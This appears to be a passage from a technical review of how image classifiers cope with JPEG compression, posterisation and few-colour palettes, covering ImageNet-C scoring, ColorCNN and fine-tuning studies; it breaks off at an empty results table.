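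Networks often learn to handle one distortion without becoming robust in general. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, a 2018 comparison over twelve kinds of degradation, found that networks trained on a particular distortion beat people on that distortion but did extremely poorly on others. If posterisation stands in for a poor sensor, a network may pass the test because it has learned to ignore flat steps of colour, but still fail on the noise and blur of a cheap camera.

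An average over many corruptions can hide such overlap. Fadhilah, Warsito and Faridah (2026), in *Enhanced Robustness in Image Classification through DistortionMix*, trained networks with changes of contrast and two kinds of noise, then tested them on nineteen corruptions that included those three. They report gains of up to 13.8% in accuracy on corrupted images. A network that gained 30 percentage points on each of the three corruptions it had trained on, and nothing on the other sixteen, would still raise its average by 4.7 points. Reporting familiar and unfamiliar corruptions separately would expose this. For posterisation, separating them requires checking the augmentation code, because an operation with the same name can leave 64 levels per channel or produce a black picture.

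## ImageNet-C: JPEG compression as a standard benchmark corruption

JPEG compression was a common test for image classifiers well before Swingler's suite. In 2016 Dodge and Karam applied it to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, ten from each class. They tested four early networks: VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and a version of 2012's AlexNet. First trials showed no significant loss of accuracy between quality 100 and 20, so they then tested only settings from 20 down to 2. They report that accuracy began to fall only below about 10.

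Blur and noise did far more harm. Even moderate blur substantially reduced the accuracy of all four networks. Random noise with a standard deviation of 90 lowered their average accuracy to below 20%, although Dodge and Karam judged that a person could still easily recognise the pictures.

Blur and JPEG both remove fine detail, but blur reduces accuracy much more. Dodge and Karam suggest that this is because the networks look for particular textures, which blur removes. Gaussian blur weakens patterns of a given size by the same proportion, whether they are strong or faint. At a standard deviation of 2 pixels, which is enough to make a network mistake a Persian cat for a toy poodle, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels loses about 70% of its strength. JPEG rounds each pattern separately, so it deletes the weak ones and keeps many of the strong ones that make up outlines. The comparison also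 depends on the ranges tested. The strongest blur had a standard deviation of 9 pixels, which leaves little but broad patches of light and dark.

### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned tests of this kind into a shared benchmark, ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions at five severity levels to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, producing 3.75 million test images. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and "digital", which includes JPEG compression, contrast, pixelation and elastic stretching. Developers may train their networks on other distortions but should not use these 15 for training.

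Posterisation is not among the benchmark's 15 corruptions, nor among the four extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning. The contrast corruption comes closest, as a side effect. At severity 5 it shrinks every pixel's distance from the channel's average to a twentieth, so a channel that spanned all 256 levels has only about 13 left once the picture is converted back to 8 bits. But those levels are adjacent, so the picture looks like thick fog and shows no banding.

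The benchmark's code specifies the JPEG settings, and the software library yamle contains an adapted copy of that code. The settings are different for the smaller versions of the benchmark, which use images 64 or 32 pixels wide.

| Severity | Quality, ImageNet-C | Brightness step, lowest frequency | Resulting step in a block's average | Quality, 64-pixel pictures | Quality, 32-pixel pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
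| 1 | 25 | 32 | 4.0 | 65 | 80 |
| 2 | 18 | 44 | 5.5 | 58 | 65 |
| 3 | 15 | 53 | 6.6 | 50 | 58 |
| 4 | 10 | 80 | 10.0 | 40 | 50 |
| 5 | 7 | 114 | 14.3 | 25 | 40 |

"JPEG at severity 3" can therefore mean quality 15, 50 or 58. Milder settings make sense for small images, because one 8 by 8 pixel block covers 1/16 of a 32 by 32 image but 1/784 of a 224 by 224 one.

Even the mildest level for full-size pictures doubles JPEG's standard step sizes. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) used qualities from 10 to 90, on the grounds that little information survives below 10 and that pictures above 90 are nearly identical to the original. ImageNet-C's levels are all at the bottom of that range, except for one below it, and none is near the default quality of 75.

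### Corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others at every level, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by AlexNet's errors. If E(s) is a network's error rate on one corruption at severity s, its corruption error (CE) is

CE = 100 × [E(1) + E(2) + E(3) + E(4) + E(5)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

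The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

AlexNet's error under JPEG, averaged over the five levels, is 60.7%. ResNet-50 has a CE of 77 for JPEG, so its average error is 0.77 × 60.7% = 46.7%. AugMix cut the network's JPEG error from 80% to 69% of AlexNet's, which is a drop from about 49% to about 42% in average error.

The division also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. Cutting a network's JPEG error by one percentage point lowers its mCE by 0.11, while the same cut for impulse noise, where AlexNet's error is 92.3%, lowers it by only 0.07.

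CE mixes robustness with accuracy, since a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean pictures usually makes fewer on damaged ones too. Relative CE separates the two by subtracting each network's clean error before taking the ratio. JPEG compression adds 22.8 points to ResNet-50's clean error of 23.9% and 17.2 points to AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of about 1.33. The published relative CE, calculated from unrounded figures, is 132. ResNet-50 is right more often than AlexNet on compressed pictures, but compression raises its error rate more. Its relative CE averaged over all 15 corruptions is 105, and Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from this that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks.

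### Where JPEG ranked

The following table gives all 15 corruptions in order of ResNet-50's average error, which follows from its CE and AlexNet's error.

| Corruption | Group | AlexNet, average error | ResNet-50, average error | ResNet-50, CE | ResNet-50, relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | weather | 56.5% | 32% | 57 | 62 |
| JPEG | digital | 60.7% | 47% | 77 | 132 |
| Fog | weather | 81.9% | 54% | 66 | 79 |
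| Elastic stretching | digital | 64.6% | 55% | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | digital | 71.8% | 55% | 77 | 111 |
| Contrast | digital | 85.3% | 61% | 71 | 89 |
| Motion blur | blur | 78.6% | 61% | 78 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | blur | 82.0% | 62% | 75 | 97 |
| Frost | weather | 82.7% | 62% | 75 | 97 |
| Zoom blur | blur | 79.8% | 64% | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | weather | 86.7% | 68% | 78 | 101 |
| Gaussian noise | noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80 | 104 |
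| Shot noise | noise | 89.4% | 73% | 82 | 107 |
| Frosted-glass blur | blur | 82.6% | 74% | 89 | 126 |
| Impulse noise | noise | 92.3% | 77% | 83 | 107 |

JPEG was the second easiest corruption for both AlexNet and ResNet-50, after brightness, but it was ResNet-50's second worst by relative CE. This is because AlexNet lost so little accuracy to JPEG that ResNet-50's loss, only a few points larger, gives a large ratio. The error rates are therefore a better measure of how much harm JPEG does.

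These figures fit Dodge and Karam's finding that noise and blur do more damage than JPEG, but not the claim that accuracy holds until quality falls below 10. AlexNet's error rose by an average of 17.2 points over five levels, or 86 points in total. Its accuracy started at 56.5%, so quality 7 could account for at most 56.5 of those points, even if AlexNet got every picture wrong. At least 29.5 points must therefore come from qualities 10 to 25, an average of at least 7 points per level. Dodge and Karam do not say whether they compressed their pictures before or after shrinking them, and compressing first would have softened the damage.

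Resistance to JPEG also varied greatly between networks, and a particular network's accuracy on clean pictures is evidently a poor guide to it. SqueezeNet, a very small network, was slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean pictures, but its CE for JPEG was 134, which means an average error of 81%. Its CE on the other 14 corruptions was between 97 and 109. VGG-19's CE for JPEG was 94, or 83 with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers.

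Hendrycks and Dietterich tried to make ResNet-50 more robust by filtering noise out of the pictures before it classified them, but its mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the filter smoothed away subtle detail even where there was no noise. The result suggests that the networks do depend on fine detail.

All these networks are old, and the evidence for newer ones is less direct. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, on ImageNet-C. It kept Gaussian noise and shot noise for further tests because accuracy fell consistently under both at severity 4. It dropped severity 5 because the damage often hides the object, which is a fair description of heavy noise but not of JPEG at quality 7.

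*COD10K-C* (2026) tested networks that find and outline camouflaged objects. SINet-v2, the most accurate of them on clean pictures, scored 0.734 on those pictures, using a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.636 under JPEG, 0.632 under rain, 0.566 under Gaussian noise and 0.549 under motion blur. Camouflage leaves only faint differences between object and background, of a kind that JPEG tends to remove, yet noise and blur did more harm. The order found in 2016 and 2019 may well hold for current classifiers, but neither result shows how many points of accuracy JPEG costs them.

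*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) includes JPEG compression among nine alterations and measures how far each one shifts a model's internal representation of the picture, instead of counting wrong labels. The representation can shift without any label changing.

### A second compression in every file

Hendrycks and Dietterich state that ImageNet-C's files are saved as "lightly compressed JPEGs" to keep the download manageable. This is a flaw in the benchmark, because its pictures with added noise, blur or fog also carry some JPEG compression.

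Ford, Gilmer and colleagues measured this effect in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). They ran the corruption code themselves and passed the results straight to the network ("in memory"), then repeated the test with the published files ("on disk"). They tested two versions of InceptionV3, one with ordinary training and one trained on images with random Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels.

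| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Ordinary, on disk | Noise-trained, in memory | Noise-trained, on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 36.6% | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 34.3% | 67.5% | 38.8% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 34.7% | 66.4% | 37.7% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 31.1% | 43.4% | 32.9% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.4% | 19.3% | 39.4% | 29.8% |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.0% | 33.1% |
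| Fog | 60.0% | 52.4% | 54.0% | 52.3% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 35.9% | 39.0% | 35.8% |

The ordinary network was between 1.5 and 9.3 points less accurate on the published files. The noise-trained network lost 27 to 29 points on the three kinds of noise, and its accuracy at the highest level of Gaussian noise fell from 57% to 10%. In one example, it correctly classified a noisy image of a space shuttle with 99% confidence but classified the compressed version as a submarine.

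The size of the drop is surprising because a person can hardly tell the two versions apart. Chroma subsampling may explain part of the drop. The noise corruption changes red, green and blue independently at every pixel, producing fine coloured speckle. If the encoder then averages colour over two-by-two blocks of pixels, the coloured part of the speckle becomes half as strong and twice as wide, so it no longer varies from one pixel to the next like the noise the network had learned to ignore.

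JPEG compression lowers accuracy on the contrast corruption for a different reason. When a picture's contrast falls to a twentieth, so do nearly all its DCT coefficients, but JPEG's step sizes stay the same. A step of 5 then does as much damage as a step of 100 would do to the original picture. As a result, light compression reduces the ordinary network's accuracy at the highest severity of the contrast corruption from 9.7% to 3.4%.

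The extra compression can also change which training method looks better. When images are corrupted in memory, training on noise lowers accuracy by about 6 points under both fog and contrast. Both drops disappear when the images are read from disk, so someone who tested only on the published files could conclude that noise training has no such side effect. The overall averages that Ford and colleagues report for the ordinary network, 45.0% in memory and 38.8% on disk, are less useful because the in-memory average leaves out three corruptions that they could not run.

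For this reason, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) kept the two versions separate when they tested 204 networks in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They used the published files for the on-disk version and wrote their own faster code for the in-memory corruptions, so small differences between their code and the original may add to the effect of compression in their results.

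Each picture in the published JPEG set was compressed heavily and then lightly. The second compression probably matters little. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) compressed ImageNet pictures repeatedly and found that ResNet-50's accuracy depended mainly on the quality setting and hardly on the number of rounds. After the first round, the coefficients are already close to multiples of the step size, so rounding them again with the same table changes almost nothing.

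ImageNet's original photographs were also JPEG files, compressed by varying amounts. *Picking Up Quantization Steps for Compressed Image Classification* (2023) examined the quantisation tables in ImageNet's training set and found a very uneven spread, so a network trained on it is exposed to some compression strengths far more often than others. However, training on JPEG photographs did not protect the noise-trained network. Its training added noise to the photographs after decoding, so it never included images that were compressed after the noise was added.

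### Do the scores carry over to new photographs?

Taori and colleagues also asked whether networks that resist corruptions do better on new, unaltered photographs. More accurate networks do better on almost any test, so they counted only the accuracy above what a network's ordinary accuracy predicted. They compared this surplus on corrupted images with the surplus on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test set. Among networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between the two surpluses was only 0.24.

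JPEG tests may still predict performance on badly compressed photographs despite their weak link to ImageNetV2, which is not a collection of bad photographs. Frames from YouTube videos are a closer test, because online video is heavily compressed. On these frames, a ResNet-50 trained with JPEG compression was 6.3 points more accurate than an ordinary one, so it may have learned to handle a real fault. But training on Gaussian noise also raised accuracy there by 4.0 points, the gains did not recur consistently on other natural test sets, and Taori and colleagues leave the cause open.

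### What five fixed levels miss

ImageNet-C has only five severity levels for each corruption, and they may all lie in the same part of the range. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the range ImageNet-C covers for nine of its corruptions. They used a scale of visual change from 0 (no visible damage) to 1 (nothing left to see), based on visual information fidelity, a formula that estimates how much of the original's visible information survives. They divided the scale into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the scale for brightness, 44% for Gaussian noise, and 33% each for motion blur and frosted-glass blur.

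Shen and colleagues instead drew the strength of each corruption at random, plotted accuracy against visual change, and took the area under the smoothed curve as the score. This changed some rankings. For example, the ResNet-50 network SIN did better than SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but worse over the full range. ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian-noise images in the milder half of that range, so accuracy there barely affects the benchmark score. JPEG has a similar gap because all five of its settings use quality 25 or below, so two networks could differ clearly at quality 50 and still tie on the benchmark.

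The full range also allows a fairer comparison with people. Hendrycks and Dietterich had called ImageNet classifiers "decidedly subhuman" under corruption without testing anyone on their images. Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 people online, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a mask of random noise, and chose one of 16 broad categories. They gave about 70,000 answers for corrupted pictures and 50,000 for clean ones. The researchers mapped the 21 networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories.

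No network matched human accuracy over the full range of visual change, and the gap was widest for blur. To score a network's closeness to people, the area by which the human curve lies above the network's is divided by the total area under the human curve, and the result is subtracted from 1. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.57 for frosted-glass blur, so the area of the human lead was 43% of the total. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people, but only once visual change passed about 0.85, where people could make out very little.

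People did about equally well under four kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise and uniform noise, in which every size of error up to a limit is equally likely. Networks did better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise when the noise was strong. Faults that look the same to a person can therefore affect a network differently, as with the noisy space shuttle before and after compression.

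Shen and colleagues tested 14 corruptions, but not JPEG compression or posterisation. Their method would work for both, because visual information fidelity applies to any operation that changes pixel values without moving the object. Until someone tests them, the claim that people handle posterised or heavily compressed pictures better than networks do rests on analogy with noise and blur.

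## ColorCNN: recognising images with very few colours

Posterisation restricts every picture to the same limited set of colours. A classifier may therefore fail on posterised pictures because there are too few colours or because those colours suit the picture poorly. Choosing the colours separately for each picture removes the second problem.

### Fixed steps and fitted palettes

The best-known way to choose an image's palette is median cut, which Paul Heckbert published in 1982. It treats each pixel as a point in a space with red, green and blue axes and starts with all the points in one box. It finds the channel with the widest range and cuts the box at that channel's median, so half the pixels fall on each side. It cuts the new boxes in the same way until there is one box per palette colour. Every pixel then takes the average colour of its box.

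Palette sizes are usually given in bits per pixel, so 1 bit means two colours and 6 bits mean 64. Posterisation is measured in bits per channel instead, and 1 bit per channel allows eight colours.

Suppose sixteen pixels show a hare on sand. The hare's four pixels have red values of 150, 152, 154 and 156, with green 10 lower than red and blue 20 lower than red. The sand's twelve pixels have red values from 190 to 212 in steps of 2, with green 20 lower than red and blue 50 lower than red. Both methods may use eight colours.

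| | Hare (red, green, blue) | Sand (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (150, 140, 130) to (156, 146, 136) | (190, 170, 140) to (212, 192, 162) |
| Posterised, two levels per channel, middle rounding | (191, 191, 191) | (191, 191, 191) |
| Median cut, eight colours | (151, 141, 131) and (155, 145, 135) | six colours, (191, 171, 141) to (211, 191, 161) |

Posterisation splits each channel at 127.5, and every value in this picture is higher, so all sixteen pixels become the same grey and the hare disappears. Median cut first separates the eight pixels with the lowest red values, which are the hare and the four darkest pixels of sand. The second round of cuts separates the hare from that sand, and the third divides each group into pairs. The smallest gap in red between hare and sand is now 36, slightly more than the original 34.

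With only two colours, median cut would stop after the first cut, and the hare would share a colour with a third of the sand. Median cut doesn't account for where pixels are or what they show, so a large background can use up colours needed for a small object.

Dithering is an optional step. The common version, by Floyd and Steinberg, spreads each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours, so an area whose colour falls between two palette colours becomes a pattern of dots with roughly the right average colour. This hides banding from people but adds fine texture that the scene doesn't have.

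### How ColorCNN chooses

In *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors*, Hou, Zheng and Gould (2020) trained a network called ColorCNN to redraw a picture in 2 to 64 colours, chosen to keep it recognisable to a classifier rather than to suit the human eye. The classifier had already been trained on ordinary pictures and was kept fixed.

For a palette of C colours, the network gives each pixel C probabilities, one per palette entry. The pixel takes the most probable entry, and each entry's colour is the average original colour of the pixels that took it. That hard choice gives no gradient to learn from, so training uses a soft version. If x(p) is the original colour of pixel p and m(p, c) is its probability of taking entry c, the palette colour t(c) and the recoloured pixel x′(p) are

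t(c) = Σ m(p, c) x(p) / Σ m(p, c), summed over all pixels, and

x′(p) = Σ m(p, c) t(c), summed over all C entries.

The recoloured picture goes to the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. ColorCNN then adjusts its own weights to reduce

loss = −log(probability of the correct label) + log2 C × (1 − average over c of the largest m(p, c)).

The second term is small when every palette entry has at least one pixel that is almost certain to be assigned to it, which discourages unused colours. Hou and colleagues also add random noise to the soft pictures, which contain more than C colours and would otherwise be too easy to recognise. In a test with eight colours, accuracy was 69.7% with both the second term and the noise, 67.5% without the second term and 67.8% without the noise.

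The loss does not measure resemblance to the original image. If giving a tabby's stripes the same colour as the rest of its fur lowers the probability of "cat", the gradient pushes those pixels towards different palette entries. Merging two shades of the wall behind the cat does not increase the loss. This is why the two-colour pictures keep wheels, windscreens, wings and fur markings that median cut often loses.

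However, because ColorCNN works from the full-colour picture, it could in principle learn to recognise the object and then produce whatever two-colour pattern the classifier responds to, even if that pattern doesn't follow the object's real outline. *Dataset Color Quantization* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. An already trained classifier scored 77% on small photographs that ColorCNN had reduced to four colours, but a network trained on such pictures and tested on ordinary ones scored below 60%. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower score to distorted textures.

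### Two colours on four datasets

Hou and colleagues tested ColorCNN on CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and tiny-imagenet-200 (Tiny200), a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives AlexNet's accuracy. The last column is derived from the gains they report over traditional palette methods, mainly median cut.

| Dataset | Classes | Width in pixels | Full colour | ColorCNN, two colours | Traditional palette, two colours |
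|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 32 | 86.8% | 82.1% | 44.5% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 32 | 62.5% | 24.8% | 16.2% |
| STL10 | 10 | 96 | 73.8% | 52.3% | 42.7% |
| Tiny200 | 200 | 64 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 11.5% |

With two well-chosen colours, AlexNet lost less than 5 points of accuracy on CIFAR10, which has very different classes, such as ships and frogs. It lost 38 points on CIFAR100, whose pictures are the same size. Two colours seem to be enough for broad categories but not for finer ones, although CIFAR100 also has only a tenth as many training pictures per class, which may explain part of the difference.

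ColorCNN loses its advantage as the palette grows. In *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors and Beyond* (2022), the same team introduced ColorCNN+, a single network for all palette sizes. An added loss term rewards it for grouping the same pixels together as median cut does. These are the results for CIFAR100 with ResNet18, a stronger classifier that scores 76.4% in full colour:

| Colours | Median cut | ColorCNN | ColorCNN+ |
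|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 17.4% | 19.9% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 33.1% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 44.0% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| 16 | 57.8% | 46.4% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 66.2% | 49.3% | 65.6% |
| 64 | 70.8% | 51.0% | 67.9% |

Compared with no imitation of median cut, strong imitation lowered ColorCNN+'s score from 23.7% to 15.5% at two colours but raised it from 60.8% to 70.4% at 64. Faithful colours therefore help with a large palette but hurt with a small one, because a small palette can't keep both the colours and the structure.

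With 64 colours from median cut, ResNet18 kept 93% of its full-colour accuracy. Posterisation to four levels per channel also allows 64 colours, but spreads them over the whole colour range, including parts that the picture never uses. Much of the accuracy lost at that setting may therefore come from where the levels are placed. CIFAR pictures are an easy test, though, because they have only 1,024 pixels, so 64 colours allows one for every 16 pixels.

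Reducing the number of colours harms recognition more in larger scenes. *Name Your Colour For the Task* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2022) applied median cut to COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which a network must find and label every object. The network's average precision fell from 45.0 in full colour to 23.2 with 64 colours. Dithering raised that to 25.6 and helped at five of the six palette sizes, whereas Hou and colleagues found it harmed classification. Picture size may explain the disagreement, because dots one pixel wide can obscure an object in a 32-pixel picture but average out across an object a few hundred pixels wide.

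### Why stronger classifiers did worse

On Tiny200 pictures that median cut had reduced to two colours, the ranking of the classifiers reversed.

| Classifier | Full colour | Two colours | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50.9% | 11.3% | 22% |
| VGG16 | 62.8% | 10.2% | 16% |
| ResNet18 | 65.5% | 6.2% | 9% |

To explain the accuracies, Hou and colleagues suggest that a stronger classifier transforms its input more, so an unfamiliar picture drifts further from the features the classifier learned. The reversal probably extends beyond Tiny200, since AlexNet also beat ResNet18 on two-colour CIFAR100 pictures, with about 16% accuracy against 10%. But the three networks differ in many respects, so comparing them can't establish that strength is the cause.

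A better test keeps the architecture the same and changes what the network learns. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained one ResNet-34 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and another on the same photographs plus stylised copies, which keep an object's shape but replace its surface texture with that of a painting. They tested both on ImageNet's validation pictures with colour and shading progressively removed. The black-and-white versions use a brightness threshold fitted to each picture, so they resemble images reduced to a two-colour palette.

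| Pictures | Ordinary training | With stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| Greyscale | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Black and white | 41.4% | 51.6% |
| Edges only | 10.8% | 25.8% |

Both versions have the same layers, yet one is 10 points better in black and white. If drift explains the failures, its size must depend heavily on training, not only on the network's strength. A more specific explanation is that the networks rely on fine detail. Hou and colleagues observe that the pictures ColorCNN+ makes for AlexNet keep mainly broad shapes, while those for VGG16 and ResNet18 keep more fine detail. Median cut to two colours destroys most of that detail, so it should hurt the stronger classifiers more. Comparing each network's internal features for the same photograph before and after recolouring would measure the drift.

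### Missing colour or an unfamiliar picture?

A crude palette removes fine colour, erases contours wherever both sides take the same colour, and fills the picture with flat areas that hardly occur in photographs. Kihara and colleagues' figures help to separate these effects. Removing all colour but keeping 256 shades of grey lowered the ordinary network's score by 11 points. Reducing those greys to black and white lowered it by another 21. For this network, then, losing shading and contours did more damage than losing hue.

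A network can need colour less than the 11-point gap suggests. Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from greyscale pictures, and it scored 69.5% in greyscale and 74.6% in colour, a gap of only 5 points. Wrong colours harmed the ordinary network about as much as missing ones. Its accuracy averaged about 60% over nine tests, each of which rotated every hue by the same angle, a change that can turn a red car green.

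Edge drawings show most clearly how much familiarity with a type of image matters. The ordinary network recognised 11% of them, but a ResNet-34 trained only on edge drawings, made with slightly different settings, recognised 56%. The drawings evidently contain enough information to identify many objects, but the ordinary network had not learned to use it.

The same holds for small palettes. Su and colleagues trained their palette network and a ResNet-18 classifier together and reached 50.6% on CIFAR100 with two colours, compared with 19.9% for ColorCNN+ with a fixed classifier. Two networks trained together can learn an encoding specific to each other, so this result does not prove that the original contours survived. Yu and colleagues avoided that problem by testing on unaltered photographs. They reduced each training picture to two colours, using only 40 different colours across the whole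 training set. The resulting network scored 79.9% on full-colour CIFAR10 pictures, compared with 95.5% after ordinary training. On ImageNet, the same treatment reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 36.0%, but with 32 colours per picture accuracy was 67.0%.

Familiarity with posterised pictures may likewise have helped EfficientNetB0 in Swingler's suite. In *Understanding Unconventional Preprocessors in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Face Identification* (Olisah and Smith, 2019), InceptionV3 could identify ten people from pictures with four to seven levels after only its final layer was replaced and trained on such pictures. Olisah and Smith report that reducing the levels could even give better results than full colour. If a classifier has not been retrained on few-colour pictures, a low score on them is therefore weak evidence that it needs fine colour.

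### Colour in newer models

Newer classifiers of everyday objects mostly cope well without colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) asked twenty people and a range of networks to sort greyscale pictures into 16 broad categories. People kept 99.9% of their accuracy, while a basic ResNet50 kept 92.4%, the newer ConvNeXtV2 96.9% and the caption-trained CLIP 98.4%. These figures are inflated because most of the pictures were ones that a ResNet50 had classified with great confidence. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Kihara and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-34 kept only 85%.

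How much accuracy a classifier loses when colours are removed depends on the task as much as the model. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical pictures, such as blood cells and skin lesions, lost much more accuracy in greyscale. A palette that works for cats and lorries could remove the colour differences a doctor looks for.

Good greyscale accuracy also doesn't mean that a model ignores colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that an object's usual colour can be read from several current models' internal signals even when the picture is grey. A model may therefore link a grey banana with yellow. Models also divide colours differently from people. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026), the ranges of colour that models treated as alike overlapped poorly with human ones, and larger models were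 not reliably closer. A palette that looks faithful to a person may therefore be a larger or smaller change for a model.

Some current systems fail almost completely without colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tested models that control a simulated robot from camera pictures and written instructions. On three sets of tasks, greyscale pictures cut the standard model's success rate from 58–89% to 0–10%. On the set that involves handling different objects, a version trained on pictures with varied lighting and colour succeeded 89.8% of the time in colour and 90.5% in greyscale. Those tasks therefore didn't require colour, and the standard model failed because it had learned to depend on it. The second model had learned to ignore colour, so it would struggle to distinguish objects that differed only in colour.

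## Fine-tuning on compressed images: lost detail or unfamiliar artefacts?

When a classifier mislabels a compressed picture, the compression may have destroyed the detail that identifies the object. Or enough detail may remain, but the classifier fails because its training pictures contained no blocking or ringing of that strength. Only a better copy of the picture can restore lost detail, whereas unfamiliar artefacts are a form of distribution shift, which further training can address.

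In *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, Ehrlich and colleagues show a photograph of a Pembroke corgi that a small network, MobileNetV2, labelled correctly before JPEG compression at quality 10 but labelled "Norwich terrier" afterwards. A copy of the network trained further on compressed images labelled the same compressed file correctly, so the file still held enough information to identify the dog. A single result could be luck, but the same comparison can be made across a whole test set.

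### Splitting the loss

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network on new data. To split an accuracy loss, researchers fine-tune a network on compressed training pictures, with their usual labels, and compare three scores:

- A, the original network on the original test pictures;
- B, the original network on the compressed test pictures;
- C, the fine-tuned network on the compressed test pictures.

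The total loss then has two parts:

A − B = (C − B) + (A − C).

The accuracy recovered by fine-tuning, C − B, counts as the effect of distribution shift, since both tests use the same compressed images. The remaining loss, A − C, estimates the effect of lost information. This is an upper estimate, because a larger network or a better training method might raise C further.

In *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?* (2023), Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues report that strong compression lowered their ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 81% to 59.5%, and that fine-tuning raised it to 73%. Fine-tuning recovered 13.5 of the 21.5 points lost, so at least 63% of the loss was due to distribution shift and at most 8 points, or 37%, to lost information. If a longer training run had reached 75%, the upper estimate for lost information would have dropped to 6 points, even though the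 compressed images were the same.

"Information" here means only the detail that helps to choose the right label. Suppose a network recognises corgis by their fur, and compression erases the fur. Fine-tuning may teach the network to use the outline of the ears instead. If its score recovers, the original drop counts as distribution shift under this split, even though the fur is gone. A high recovery therefore shows that the compressed pictures are still recognisable, but the original network may well have depended on the detail that disappeared.

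### Three tasks, down to a tenth of a bit per pixel

Janeiro and colleagues measured compression in bits per pixel, the size of the file in bits divided by the number of pixels. An uncompressed colour picture has 24, and ImageNet's JPEG files average about 5.2. The tests ran from 2 down to 0.1, where a 224 by 224 pixel picture takes up about 630 bytes. Instead of JPEG, they used two newer conventional codecs, WebP and BPG, and two neural codecs, in which one network turns the picture into a compact code and another reconstructs the picture from that code.

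Besides classification, the study covered object detection in COCO's everyday scenes and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. It scored detection by mean average precision (mAP) and segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. Both scores are out of 100 here.

Janeiro and colleagues fine-tuned a separate network for each compression level. They also gave the original networks the same amount of extra training on original pictures and took the better version as the baseline, so the recovery cannot come from extra practice alone. At 0.1 bits per pixel they found:

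| Task | Codec | Original pictures | Compressed, before fine-tuning | Compressed, after | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | BPG | 81% | 59.5% | 73% | 63% |
| Detection, mAP | neural | 42.5 | 32.5 or less | above 37.5 | more than half |
| Segmentation, mIoU | neural | 44.5 | 30.5 | 42 | 82% |

The rows use different codecs, so the shares cannot be used to rank the tasks. With milder compression, fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the loss in detection and segmentation. A fine-tuned detector scored 42.0 at 0.4 bits per pixel with one of the neural codecs, from files less than a tenth of the original size. Segmentation recovered fully at 0.6 bits per pixel, but classification was still about 2 points short at 1 bit per pixel.

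How much useful information survives compression depends on more than file size. BPG harmed classification the least and segmentation the most. In detection, a network fine-tuned on BPG images did worse than an unadapted network on images from the neural codecs.

### Fine-tuning against artefact removal

Ehrlich and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2020 with JPEG itself, on nine classifiers, four networks that detect or outline objects and seven segmentation networks. They compressed the pictures before shrinking them, which makes the damage milder than in ImageNet-C. The classifiers lost between 0.8 and 1.5 points at quality 50, and between 6.7 and 14.2 at quality 10. For fine-tuning, they chose the quality at random between 10 and 90, so each network had to handle the whole range, as it would in most real uses.

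They also tried artefact removal, in which a second network repairs the picture and the classifier stays unchanged. The general version used an existing repair network. For the targeted version, they trained that network further to minimise the difference between the classifier's raw outputs for the repaired picture and for the original picture. This training needs no labels. The table gives some of the results at quality 10.

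| Network | Original pictures | No remedy | General repair | Targeted repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
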